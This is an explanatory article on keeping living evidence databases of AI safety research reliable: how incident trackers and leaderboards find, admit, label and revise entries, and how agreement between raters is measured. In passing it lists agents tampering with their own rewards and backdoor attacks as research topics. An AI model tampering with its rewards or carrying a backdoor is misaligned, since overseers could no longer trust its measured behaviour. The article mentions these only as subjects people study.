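# Keeping living evidence databases of AI safety research reliable

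## What a living evidence database is and who relies on one

A living evidence database is a review, tracker or leaderboard that its maintainers keep updating after publication. In AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, these databases record incidents in which AI systems caused harm, risks that researchers have described, datasets for testing models, and models' test scores. Policymakers, journalists and researchers use figures from these databases, and some also include figures from one another.

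People keep such databases because an ordinary review starts to go out of date before it is published. Elliott, Turner and colleagues (2014) compiled figures for medicine in *Living Systematic Reviews*. Reviewers commonly published more than a year after their last literature search. Two years after publication, 23% of the reviews that nobody had updated lacked new evidence that would have substantively changed their conclusions about a treatment's benefits or harms.

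Reviews of AI can age faster still. The first International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science for governments, came out in January 2025. By October, its chair and two lead writers had published an early update. One example in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from experts in over 100 fields. The best models answered about 5% of the questions correctly at the start of the year and about 25% by October.

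Revision keeps a database current but makes it harder to check and quote. The words in a printed report stay the same, but a number on a web page may change after someone quotes it, and a reader who notices the difference has to work out whether the writer misquoted it or the keeper changed it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group that keeps several databases of AI risks and incidents, asks AI assistants in written guidance to treat its resources as living datasets and to check its pages before they give an exact count, date or version number.

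### Three kinds of database and their common parts

A systematic review is a literature review with an explicit method for finding and choosing studies, so that others could repeat the work. In a living systematic review, the authors rerun the search and add new studies as they appear.

A tracker is a curated list of events, papers, risks or policies, with one entry for each, that editors or software keep up to date. It doesn't have to be based on a fixed search, and some trackers rely heavily on public submissions.

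A leaderboard is a public table or chart that ranks AI models by measured scores. The people who maintain one often run the tests themselves, while those who maintain reviews and trackers mostly collect what others have published.

All living evidence databases have the same working parts. Suppose a self-driving car kills a pedestrian and a tracker records the death. Somebody finds a news report and submits it (the search). An editor decides that the event qualifies and opens a record for it (the entry). A person or a program then assigns the record a category (the label), such as failures of AI system safety, from a fixed set called a taxonomy. The record adds one to the total for that category and year (the computed figure), and that total is specific to the database as it stood on a particular date (the version). On a leaderboard, the search is the choice of which models to test, and the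 entry is a model's score.

Errors in a database carry over into the analyses built on it. The AI Incident Database, for instance, computes a "reporting lag", the gap between the date of an incident and the publication of the first report about it. A wrong date in one entry changes that figure, and a reader who sees only a chart of the lag cannot detect the error.

### Where the living systematic review came from

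When Elliott and colleagues coined "living systematic review" in 2014, they cited as an earlier example the Oxford Database of Perinatal Trials, a pioneering project whose plan included a library of trial overviews, updated when new data became available. They were concerned about how long new studies took to appear in reviews. They reported an analysis of 792 study reports on neurotrauma (injuries to the brain and spinal cord) included in 73 systematic reviews. The median time between a study's publication and that of the review that included it ranged from 2.5 to 6.5 years, depending on the topic. The usual remedy was to prioritize the reviews most in need of an update, but the others became outdated, and even the prioritized ones took many months to publish.

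Their proposal changed the ordinary systematic review in several ways. The review was published as a permanent online page instead of a finished article. The search ran continuously and fed new studies into the review, so the work was moderate and steady instead of coming in occasional bursts. The author team had to keep track of its earlier decisions as members came and went over a long period.

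The fourth change was statistical. Many systematic reviews contain a meta-analysis, a calculation that combines the results of several studies into one estimate. If reviewers repeat a significance test each time a study arrives, the risk of a false positive rises. Early estimates also tend to fluctuate because they rest on few studies. Elliott and colleagues described two ways to handle this. Sequential methods adjust the test for repetition, but they are controversial in meta-analysis, partly because estimates publicised for passing a significance test may be biased. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution, which describes what is plausible before the data come in, and this can prevent a premature conclusion that a treatment works.

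They also worked out how peer review could keep pace:

- If the search turns up nothing, the authors change only the date of the last search.
- If new studies barely move the estimate and leave the conclusions alone, an editor's check is enough.
- If the estimate or the conclusions change significantly, the review goes back through rapid but full peer review.

Readers would cite a version number or date and the day they consulted the page. The article set no interval for updates, and how often medical teams actually make them is a separate question. AI safety databases have adopted continual updating more readily than review. Most trackers and leaderboards are on their maintainers' own websites, where changes can be published without going through a journal editor.

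### The main databases in AI safety

The Responsible AI Collaborative, an organisation set up for the purpose, maintains the AI Incident Database. Each entry covers one event, such as a facial recognition error that leads to the arrest of an innocent person, and includes the published reports about it. The Collaborative says the database's users include product developers, public relations managers and policy researchers. The database was still inviting submissions in July 2026. It relies heavily on its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, whom the site credited with 902 new incidents, compared with 93 for the next named contributor.

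The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs an AI incident monitor for policymakers. Software builds the entries from news coverage, and each entry covers one incident or hazard. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) still listed the monitor among the databases that collect incident reports.

MIT's Incident Tracker takes its entries from the AI Incident Database rather than collecting incidents itself, and uses a large language model to label each one by cause, type of risk and severity of harm. It grew out of a tool that Mylius (2025) presented as a proof of concept in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*. Simon Mylius told *TIME* that the lack of a comprehensive structure in the underlying database made it very hard to see trends. By November 2026 the tracker covered 1,600 incidents, and both *TIME*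 and the 2026 World Disasters Report had used it. The project's main page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, asks readers to take the trends as indicative only, because reporting is voluntary and the sample is therefore biased to some degree. That caution is easily lost when others reuse the tracker's results.

The same group keeps the AI Risk Repository, which records risks that people have described, whether or not they have happened. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, it holds more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks. Each entry covers one risk and links it to its source paper, a supporting quotation and a page number. MIT offers the repository to researchers, auditors, companies and regulators, and released an updated version in December 2025.

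The best-known leaderboard of the group belongs to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each entry in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is one model's time horizon. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR's statistical fit predicts that the model will succeed half the time. When the page was copied in August, its latest logged update was from May 2026, but the measurements have continued. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported new results for public models. The same update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relayed an MIT Technology Review story.

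An unusually wide range of people use METR's figures. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed them for 26 AI systems with a more flexible statistical model. The research group Epoch AI republishes them, but its *METR Time Horizons* introduces the figure as based on the longest task a model can complete, which is a little looser than METR's definition. By METR's definition, a model with a two-hour horizon fails many two-hour tasks and completes some longer ones.

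SafetyPrompts is a smaller and more specialised catalogue, which Paul Röttger and colleagues launched in 2024. Each entry is an open dataset for testing or improving the safety of language models. The catalogue suits researchers who need a test and want to avoid duplicating an existing one.

The International AI Safety Report is a borderline case of a living evidence database. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila provide its secretariat, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominate its advisory panel. It has no entries in the strict sense; the nearest equivalent is a finding with its reference. Each edition stays as published, and revisions appear in further documents. Two "Key Updates" followed the first edition in October and November 2025, and a second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February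 2026. The report is intended for policymakers, and Australia's government republished the International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) on its website. The second edition has a narrower scope than the first, which also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, so the absence of one of those topics in 2026 does not mean that the evidence has disappeared.

### Four tests of reliability

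A database can be unreliable in several ways at once, and fixing one problem can make another worse, so it helps to test for each separately.

The first requirement is accuracy. Entries should match their sources, labels should fit the taxonomy's definitions, and computed figures should follow from the entries. An outsider can test this by checking a sample against the original sources. This is fairly easy with the AI Risk Repository, which provides quotations and page numbers, but much harder with METR's leaderboard, because some tasks are private and a full evaluation involves about a thousand runs.

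A database is current if new work appears in it soon enough for the people who use it. No database includes everything immediately, so it helps users to know how far behind it is and whether its maintainers disclose this. In August 2026, for example, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 on its page as recent models without a time horizon, and warned readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models.

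Traceability means that a reader can find out what changed, when and why. A reader can test this by comparing two snapshots (copies saved on different dates) and checking whether the changelog (the public list of changes) accounts for every difference.

Recoverability means that a reader who has a figure from an old report, and the date its author looked it up, can still find that figure as it stood on that date. Small things can make this harder. The UK government's page for DSIT's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) now carries a notice that the publication "was withdrawn". In science that word usually means that something is wrong with the work, but the report had only moved to its own website, as the rest of the notice explains.

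Keeping a database current can make it harder to recover its earlier contents, and METR's page for early 2026 is an example. On 20 February METR added a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, then a new model from the company Anthropic. On 3 March it corrected "a regularization mistake that affected our measurements" (regularization keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely). Two days later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the model's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, was using the figure to revise a forecast less than two months old.

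A journalist who copied the figure from the page on 1 March would have cited the same page, model and test version (Time Horizon 1.1) as the first writer, but with the figure from before the correction. The log entry is dated and includes a reason, so readers can trace the change. But it doesn't list any models or the old and new values, so readers can't recover the journalist's number from the log alone.

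METR could have avoided some of this by holding the February figure back for more checks. But an evaluation already takes at least one to two weeks, and Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after its predecessor, so a long delay would have taken up much of the time in which the model was new. The alternative is to publish quickly and keep what each revision replaces. METR did this when it moved from version 1.0 of the test to 1.1, and the public data repository holds the data for both (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

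## Finding new work and deciding what gets an entry

The people who run a database can correct a published entry, but they can't correct one they never created. To create an entry, they search for candidates, such as news reports or papers, screen them against rules for inclusion, check whether the database already covers the same event or paper, and write a new entry if it doesn't. Software can do any of these steps. At each step, relevant items can drop out and irrelevant ones can get in.

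### How the AI Incident Database admits an incident

The AI Incident Database publishes the rules its editors follow. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the current version, dated 1 October.

The rules distinguish reports from incidents. A report is a source document, such as a news article or a court filing, and editors keep its wording as published. An incident is the editors' record of an event, with a title, a date and a description of about 500 characters. The editors don't investigate whether an allegation is true, so they write "reportedly" or "allegedly" where the facts are in dispute.

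To become an incident, a submission has to pass five questions:

- Is there a specific event, or a traceable series of events?
- Can the editor identify an AI system, even without knowing the exact model?
- Did the system help to cause the harm?
- Did someone or something suffer harm, or nearly suffer it, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
- Does at least one source support the essential facts?

For the third question, editors apply a but-for test, asking whether this particular harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. If so, they exclude the event. The system doesn't have to be the only cause or even the main one. But if a company's AI programme leaks employee data because of ordinary failures in access control, the editors exclude the leak because AI played no part in it, even though AI is the purpose of the programme.

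The answer to the fourth question depends on who or what prevented the harm. If a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, that is near harm and belongs in the database. If the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, the event usually doesn't belong, because a built-in safeguard prevented the harm. A voice-cloning scam also qualifies if a bank employee stops it just before the victim transfers the money. The database therefore holds few cases of built-in safeguards working, so nobody can use it to estimate how often they fail.

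Risks that have not yet caused an event go into a separate category, the "issue". McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) explained in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that the editors introduced it because such reports were piling up in their review queue. One of their examples was research showing that small changes to a street sign can fool a machine learning system, which was not an incident because nobody had yet exploited the weakness. A chatbot outage usually does not qualify even as an issue, however many users complain, unless it has a serious effect such as interrupting emergency care.

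Before creating a record, the editor searches for an existing one by company, system, place and distinctive phrases. The editor adds later articles about the same event to the existing record, along with reports of any resulting lawsuit, recall or fine. For example, a robotaxi blocking an ambulance and a regulator's investigation months later count as one incident. A separate event with the same system, similar causes and similar harms is a "variant". Disinformation campaigns are harder to count because editors may record the whole campaign as one incident and also give an episode within it its own record if it has, for example, a distinct victim or date. The total number of incidents therefore depends partly on editorial judgement.

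### Two borderline cases

Two entries from the OECD's monitor show how these rules apply to less obvious cases. In the first, the OECD describes a South Korean distributor that used AI to restore the film *A City of Sadness* without proper authorisation. The restoration changed faces and the number of fingers on people's hands, and a public backlash led to a ban on the screening.

The event is specific, and the editor doesn't need to know which restoration tool the distributor used. The AI caused the distortions, so the case passes the but-for test. It is less clear that there was harm, since a bad restoration might be just a bad product. But Atherton and McGregor count damage to intangible property and to reputations as harm, and they ask whether the consequence matters beyond the malfunction itself. An unauthorised, disfigured version of a well-known film and a banned screening probably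 meet that standard. If the distributor had noticed the distorted faces in-house and dropped the project, the same defects would have been a product error. Similarly, the editors count invented legal citations once a lawyer files them, but not while they remain in a private draft.

The second entry concerns a US appeals court ruling. According to the OECD, the court upheld a finding that Ross Intelligence infringed Thomson Reuters' copyright by training its AI legal search engine on material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. The harm is clear, but whether AI caused it is in question. On a strict reading, the database's rules exclude the case because Ross copied the material to build an AI system, and AI cannot merely be the intended use of the data. An editor could reply that the finished search engine did the damage by competing with Westlaw. Since the rules are defaults,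 the editor could then admit the case and explain why in a note. Even then, the appeal ruling would go in the record of the original infringement, not a separate one.

The OECD's definition covers harm from the development of an AI system as well as its use, explicitly including breaches of intellectual property rights. The same intellectual property dispute can therefore count as an incident in one database and fall outside the scope of another, and both classifications can be correct.

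### The OECD's automated intake

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor's software finds and labels new entries every day. The software sorts events into incidents, where AI led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could.

1. Event Registry, a news-monitoring service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same happening into an event. The monitor takes the events tagged with AI concepts, about 1,000 a day.
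2. GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, filters out events that seem unrelated to harm, working from a summary of each. The larger GPT-4o then classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
3. The same two models classify each article separately, and the most common label decides. If an event starts as an incident but two of its three articles come out as hazards, it becomes a hazard.
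4. A third model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary and other details from three articles in different news outlets.
5. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The OECD still listed these three models on 2 December 2026, although OpenAI released all of them between May 2024 and January 2025. The same page gives the output as around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and an average of 30 in another.

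Majority labelling keeps one misread article from mislabelling an event. It works less well when several outlets rewrite the same agency story, because the labels on those articles are not independent. The software collects articles for only four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to end up as separate events. A court case that lasts for years could therefore produce several entries, whereas the AI Incident Database would attach each new ruling to one record.

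The AI Incident Database relies on people to find and submit reports, and according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media reach it. Often a single prolific submitter supplies many of the reports for one incident. One such person described stopping when new articles no longer added anything interesting, or when they ran out of time. The number of reports on an incident is therefore a poor measure of how much attention it received. The editors also file statistical evidence of harm, such as a disparity across thousands of decisions, as an issue rather than an incident if they can't tie it to identifiable events.

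In late March 2026 the OECD listed about 14,136 incidents and hazards, while MIT's tracker, which takes its entries from the AI Incident Database, covered 1,600 incidents in November. Part of the gap comes from the OECD's wider search and part from different definitions. One OECD entry is a German minister's proposal to put cameras with facial recognition in train stations. Nothing had happened yet, so the proposal would count as an issue at most in the AI Incident Database.

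### Recall, precision and the papers that screening loses

Researchers measure screening errors with recall, the share of relevant items that the screening keeps, and precision, the share of kept items that are relevant. The OECD's *Event Registry data* reports 90% recall and 89% precision for the classifier that the OECD used until November 2024. The OECD's description of its current pipeline gives no equivalent figures, so readers can't tell how many reported incidents the newer models miss.

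More evidence comes from reviews of research, especially in medicine. *The Phases of Living Evidence Synthesis Using AI* (Song, Lian and colleagues, 2026, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*) found 24 studies that used or developed AI or partly automated tools for living reviews. The studies involved 34 tools. Nine of them reported recall, with a mean of 96.24%, and eight reported precision, which ranged from 0.2% to 100%.

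Screening with 96% recall loses about 40 of every 1,000 relevant papers. If the search that supplied the candidates also found only 96% of the relevant papers, the database would include about 922 of every 1,000 that exist. The 96% figure is a rough average because it gives every study equal weight regardless of size, uses the midpoint where a study reported a range, and includes one study that measured data extraction rather than screening.

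Precision varies so much partly because it depends on how rare relevant papers are. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* (2026) reports that AI screening has a specificity, the share of irrelevant papers correctly rejected, of between 44.2% and 80.9%. Suppose a search returns 10,000 papers, of which 1,000 are relevant, and the screening keeps 960 of the relevant ones. With a specificity of 80.9%, it also keeps 1,719 irrelevant papers and precision is 36%, whereas with a specificity of 44.2%, it keeps 5,022 irrelevant papers and precision is 16%.

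Keeping an irrelevant paper is easier to correct than rejecting a relevant one. An editor who reads the kept papers will notice an irrelevant one and delete it, so low precision mostly wastes time. Nobody reads the rejected papers, so nobody will notice a relevant one among them, and the next search will probably skip it because the software has already processed it. The maintainers have to read a sample of the rejected papers to find out what they are missing. If the missed papers use unusual vocabulary or come from a new line of work, the database will be weakest where the field is changing.

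The tools still saved work. In one study in the review, they cut screening time per abstract by 45.9%. But automation is concentrated in the early steps. Song and colleagues counted 18 tools for searching and screening and 20 for extracting data or assessing bias, but only one, RobotReviewer LIVE, for updating the published review. A team can therefore automate finding new studies but may still have to revise the conclusions by hand.

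### What counts as AI safety research

Calculating recall requires deciding which papers are relevant, and researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety. Some associate the field mainly with existential risk, the danger that advanced AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues that this framing excludes people who work on other safety problems, misleads the public, and creates resistance to safety measures among those who doubt the existential risk.

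They tested the broader view with a systematic review. On 1 November 2023 they searched Web of Science and Scopus, two indexes of mostly peer-reviewed work, for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" and a term for some stage in a system's life. They found 2,666 papers and added 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers, which brought in some preprints (papers posted online before peer review). They then removed papers that were not mainly about AI, applied only to one narrow domain, or did not include a clear need for safe AI in their stated motivation. This left 383 papers.

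Of the 383 papers, 110 dealt with noise and outliers, meaning systems that fail on messy or unusual data. Only 20 dealt with "undesirable behaviour", a category that covers both agents tampering with their own rewards and existential risk.

The review shows that there is a large literature on everyday safety problems. It is weaker evidence about proportions, which depend on what the review included. Searching for "robust," a common word in machine learning, brings in many papers about noisy data. The review also left out most preprints and all discussion on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where people who worry about existential risk publish much of their work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledged both omissions. The motivation rule could also lead to different decisions on two papers with the same method because their introductions were written differently.

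In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) chose papers differently than in their earlier work. They extended the safety collection with papers, including preprints, from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They compared it with an AI ethics collection made up of every paper from two conferences, AIES and FAccT, since 2018.

| Boundary | Date of search | Papers |
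|---|---|---|
| Safety, mainly peer-reviewed | November 2023 | 383 |
| Safety, with preprints from 35 laboratories and researchers | July 2025 | 1,780 |
| Safety as above, plus two AI ethics conferences | July 2025 | 3,555 |

The first two rows are 20 months apart, so some of the growth is new research rather than a wider boundary. The last two rows have the same date, but the field is twice as large in the last one. The topics also change. The ethics papers add racial disparity, facial recognition and the lack of any way to appeal against automated decisions. Reward tampering, backdoor attacks and self-improving agents appear almost only in the safety papers.

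A keeper who wants to cover both AI safety and AI ethics will have to search for each deliberately. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score how far each paper engages with the other field, checked some of the results themselves, and classified 95.4% of papers as "disengagement". About 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field. Following citations from a few safety papers would therefore miss much of the ethics literature.

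A narrow scope is reasonable for a database about loss of control over AI, and a broad one suits a regulator who has to deal with every kind of harm. Either way, the maintainers need to publish their search terms, sources and reasons for exclusion. Otherwise, when the number of papers rises, readers can't tell whether researchers wrote more or the maintainers started including more of what was written.

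### Language, press attention and secrecy

Incident databases have a further problem, because many relevant incidents never become public. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters that an incident must pass through to be recorded. The harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognise that AI failed, a record has to survive, and the record has to reach a person who reports it. Then the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's scope.

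Small differences at each filter multiply. If incidents in one country have a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters, 53% of them reach the database. If the chance in another country is 70%, only 12% do. If both countries had the same number of incidents, the first would appear to have more than four times as many. The paper gives the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. Nobody can afford to sue, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having named the pattern.

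As expected, the databases cover some countries much more than others. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that three countries account for 60% of the entries in AIAAIC, another public collection of AI incidents. It also found that the AI Incident Database mostly covers systems from American companies and draws its reports mainly from American and European newspapers. Combining databases is of limited help when they share the same bias. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) pooled child-related incidents from AIAAIC, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, all of which rely predominantly on English-language sources. All three probably also undercount slow harms, such as growing emotional dependence on a chatbot, because these rarely produce a single event to report.

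Press attention also changes over time. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), by the OECD monitor's team, reports that the number of incidents in the news is rising while their share of all AI news events is stable. The rising count may therefore reflect the growth of AI news as a whole. But the stable share doesn't prove that AI has become no more harmful, because it would also stay flat if harm and coverage grew together.

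Secrecy is harder to correct for. OECD's *AI Incidents* acknowledges that many incidents are never disclosed publicly. Companies have reasons to keep failures quiet, and governments may suppress terrorism-related incidents on national security grounds. Large, well-known companies, by contrast, attract reporters. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares incidents with companies' disclosures to US regulators, lists over-representation of large English-speaking companies as a limitation. A company with many entries may have dangerous products, many users or just a lot of press coverage. Atherton and McGregor therefore warn against using incident counts as safety rates without a measure of exposure, such as miles driven or conversations held.

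Editors can reduce this bias by searching local news outlets, regulators' notices and sources in other languages, as Atherton and McGregor recommend where feasible. The OECD is developing an open submission process and plans to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities. These sources would add incidents that journalists overlooked, but not incidents known only inside the company involved.

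### Fake papers in the search results

Databases of research can also take in fake studies. Better screening for relevance doesn't help, because a well-made fake is relevant. Sam Reynolds and colleagues, who study how to synthesise evidence on conservation, warned of this in a comment in *Nature* in July 2025. The University of Cambridge's summary of the comment, also titled *Will AI speed up literature reviews or derail them entirely?*, describes their concern that language models will flood science with convincing fake manuscripts and doctored data. It also mentions the AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI and its collaborators, which wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a major machine learning conference. That paper was an experiment in automated research rather than a fraud, but it shows that reviewers at AI venues may accept machine-written text.

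Reynolds and colleagues proposed a decentralised network of living evidence databases, in which software would gather and screen papers, remove compromised studies and recalculate the results under human supervision. One of them explained in *Is AI poisoning the scientific literature?* (2025) that the network would replace giant repositories that a single party could erase. The plan speeds up the removal of fake papers once someone has identified them, but does less to identify them. A database that adds papers automatically will also add fakes.

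There may be many fake papers to find. Journals had retracted around 55,000 papers for various reasons, according to Popular Science's *Fake papers are contaminating the world's scientific literature*, and people who screen for fraud estimated that as many as several hundred thousand fakes might be in circulation. One of the article's co-authors built the Problematic Paper Screener, which checks 130 million papers every week for nine types of clue that a paper may be fake, according to The Conversation's version of the article. These figures cover science as a whole, so they don't show how many fakes AI safety databases contain.

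Searching by following citations can also turn up invented references. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports on fake references that were correctly formatted, fitted the topic and named real researchers. A program that collects studies from reference lists could create an entry for a study that doesn't exist.

Accepting only peer-reviewed papers would exclude much of the newest AI safety work, which appears first as preprints and blog posts, and it wouldn't solve the problem because peer reviewers miss fakes too. A simpler precaution is to confirm that each source exists before creating an entry. The researchers in CIDRAP's report want publishers to check references automatically before peer review. Editors at the AI Incident Database must already open the source behind any citation, quotation, date or web address that an AI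 tool gives them.

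## Classifying entries and settling disagreements

Once an editor admits an entry, someone has to label it, and many of the figures people quote from these databases are counts of labels. For example, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies 3% of reported incidents at the risk level the European Union's AI Act prohibits and 35% at the level below it, "high risk". Another person could read the same reports just as carefully and get different percentages.

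### Why careful readers disagree

In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2025), Paeth, Atherton and colleagues searched the more than 750 incidents then in the database for cases that were hard to handle under its editing rules. They found four kinds of ambiguity.

Some incidents have no clear beginning or end. For example, Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm became part of the process, and the harm lasted long after the accusations because many children went into foster care. Two readers could date this incident differently, or disagree about whether to count it as one incident or one for each family.

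Other incidents repeat. The same model of car can crash several times, and the reports often lack the technical details needed to distinguish the causes. A translation program can make the same sexist error for thousands of users.

Some harms are visible only across a whole society. YouTube's recommendation system reportedly showed more election fraud content to people who already doubted the election. It is hard to say that any one viewer was harmed, so the label depends on whether the reader thinks political polarisation is a harm.

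The last difficulty is missing facts. Sometimes a company has the information but hasn't published it, and sometimes nobody has it, for instance because the system's logs no longer exist. Judgments of cause, including the but-for test, always involve some guesswork.

Annotators must also judge how severe a harm was. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote a taxonomy of harm for the AI Incident Database. In *CSETv0*, an early set of its labels, harm is "minor" if it did limited damage to civil liberties and "moderate" if it materially affected them. A wrongful arrest that ends after one night could fit either definition. The set covers 100 incidents, and for 44 of them the annotators recorded that it was unclear whether harm had happened or only nearly happened.

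Categories can also overlap. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes the taxonomy of seven domains and 24 subdomains that MIT uses for both its repository and its tracker. AI-generated disinformation, for example, fits both "misinformation" and "malicious actors and misuse". One reviewer coded each risk, discussing it with the team where relevant. Coders put risks that fit more than one category in the single most relevant one, but two people can reasonably disagree about which one that is. In a later version of the paper, Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally tested whether independent users can apply the categories reliably.

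Two different labels for the same incident don't conflict if they describe different aspects of it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes taxonomies that classify incidents by cause from those that classify them by harm. If facial recognition leads police to arrest the wrong person, the cause might be the system's poor performance on blurred images, and the harm might be a civil rights violation. An analyst who combines labels from both kinds of taxonomy in one chart will count this incident twice.

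### What reduces the disagreement

Paeth and colleagues describe several remedies. In the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, which classifies technical causes, annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential" and save their reasons and the passage they relied on. A later editor who finds better evidence can then upgrade a "potential" cause to "known" without starting again. The database has a "variant" category for repeated incidents. Specialised databases can also help, such as the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, which covers only one kind of event, so its editors can bring more expertise to each incident.

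CSET broke the hard question of how to rate harm into easier ones. In the labels that the AI Incident Database publishes as *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, the annotator first decides whether any tangible harm occurred, ignoring whether AI was involved. Separate questions cover whether the system was AI, whether its behaviour can be linked directly to the outcome, and whether there is a specific victim. The overall harm level takes all these answers into account. Many questions allow "maybe" as an answer, and annotators can add notes. If two annotators give different harm levels, an editor can see which question they answered differently.

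According to Paeth and colleagues, revising the definitions and questions reduced variation between annotators but did not eliminate it, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences. A database therefore needs a way to measure how much disagreement remains.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

The obvious measure is the percentage of entries on which two raters agree, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. Jacob Cohen, an American psychologist, introduced kappa in 1960 to correct for this:

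kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two people each read 100 papers and decide whether each one is about AI safety.

| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: yes | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Rater A: no | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 80 of the 100 papers, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each rater says yes half the time. If their answers were unrelated, they would both say yes to 25% of papers (0.5 × 0.5) and both say no to another 25%, so expected agreement is 0.50. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.60.

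Now suppose that most of the papers are about AI safety.

| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: yes | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Rater A: no | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The raters agree more often, on 90 papers out of 100. But each says yes 90% of the time, so they would agree on 82% of papers by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

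Some researchers treat this as a flaw in kappa. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) reports that a program for sorting papers matched expert labels in 87% of cases but had a kappa of only 0.618. It argues that kappa is unfairly low when one category is much more common, and recommends Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and gave 0.843. AC1 is 0.60 for the first table above and about 0.88 for the second, whereas kappa is lower for the second.

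The better measure depends on what the labels are for. Of the 15 papers in the second table that at least one rater rejected, both rejected only five. That makes 0.44 a good reason for concern if the database needs the raters to spot papers that don't belong, but if it only needs most labels to be right, 0.44 makes the labels seem less reliable than they are. The simplest solution is to publish the whole table so that readers can calculate either number.

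The same percentage agreement can correspond to very different values of kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance. While choosing documents for the repository, two members of Slattery and colleagues' team screened the same 23 articles as a trial and agreed on 21, or 91%. If each accepted one article that the other rejected, kappa would be 0.83 if they both accepted 11 and both rejected 10, but 0.45 if they both accepted only one and both rejected 20.

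### When the categories have an order

Ordinary kappa counts every disagreement equally. That makes sense for categories like "privacy" and "misinformation", but not for a severity scale, where rating an incident 2 instead of 3 is a smaller disagreement than rating it 1 instead of 4. Cohen's weighted kappa, from 1968, gives each disagreement a penalty. In the quadratic version, the penalty is the square of the distance between the two ratings:

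quadratic weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed squared distance) / (average squared distance expected by chance)

With squared weights, a disagreement of one step counts as 1, two steps as 4 and three steps as 9. Suppose two raters score 100 incidents from 1 to 4, each using every score 25 times. The average squared distance between their scores would be 2.5 by chance. If they disagree on 20 incidents by one step each, the observed average is 0.2 and weighted kappa is 0.92. If they disagree on 20 incidents by three steps each, the average is 1.8 and weighted kappa is 0.28. Ordinary kappa is 0.73 in both cases.

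Researchers often describe kappa values with terms from Landis and Koch: 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and above 0.80 "almost perfect". These boundaries are conventions, and a "moderate" kappa may be high enough for spotting broad patterns but much too low for a label that names a company.

### The MIT pilot

In June 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative published a pilot study of how well language models label incidents for its Incident Tracker. The team chose 10 incidents, one from each of the seven domains and a second from each of the three most common. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports separately, following the same instructions as the models and using no outside information. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a label for each rating.

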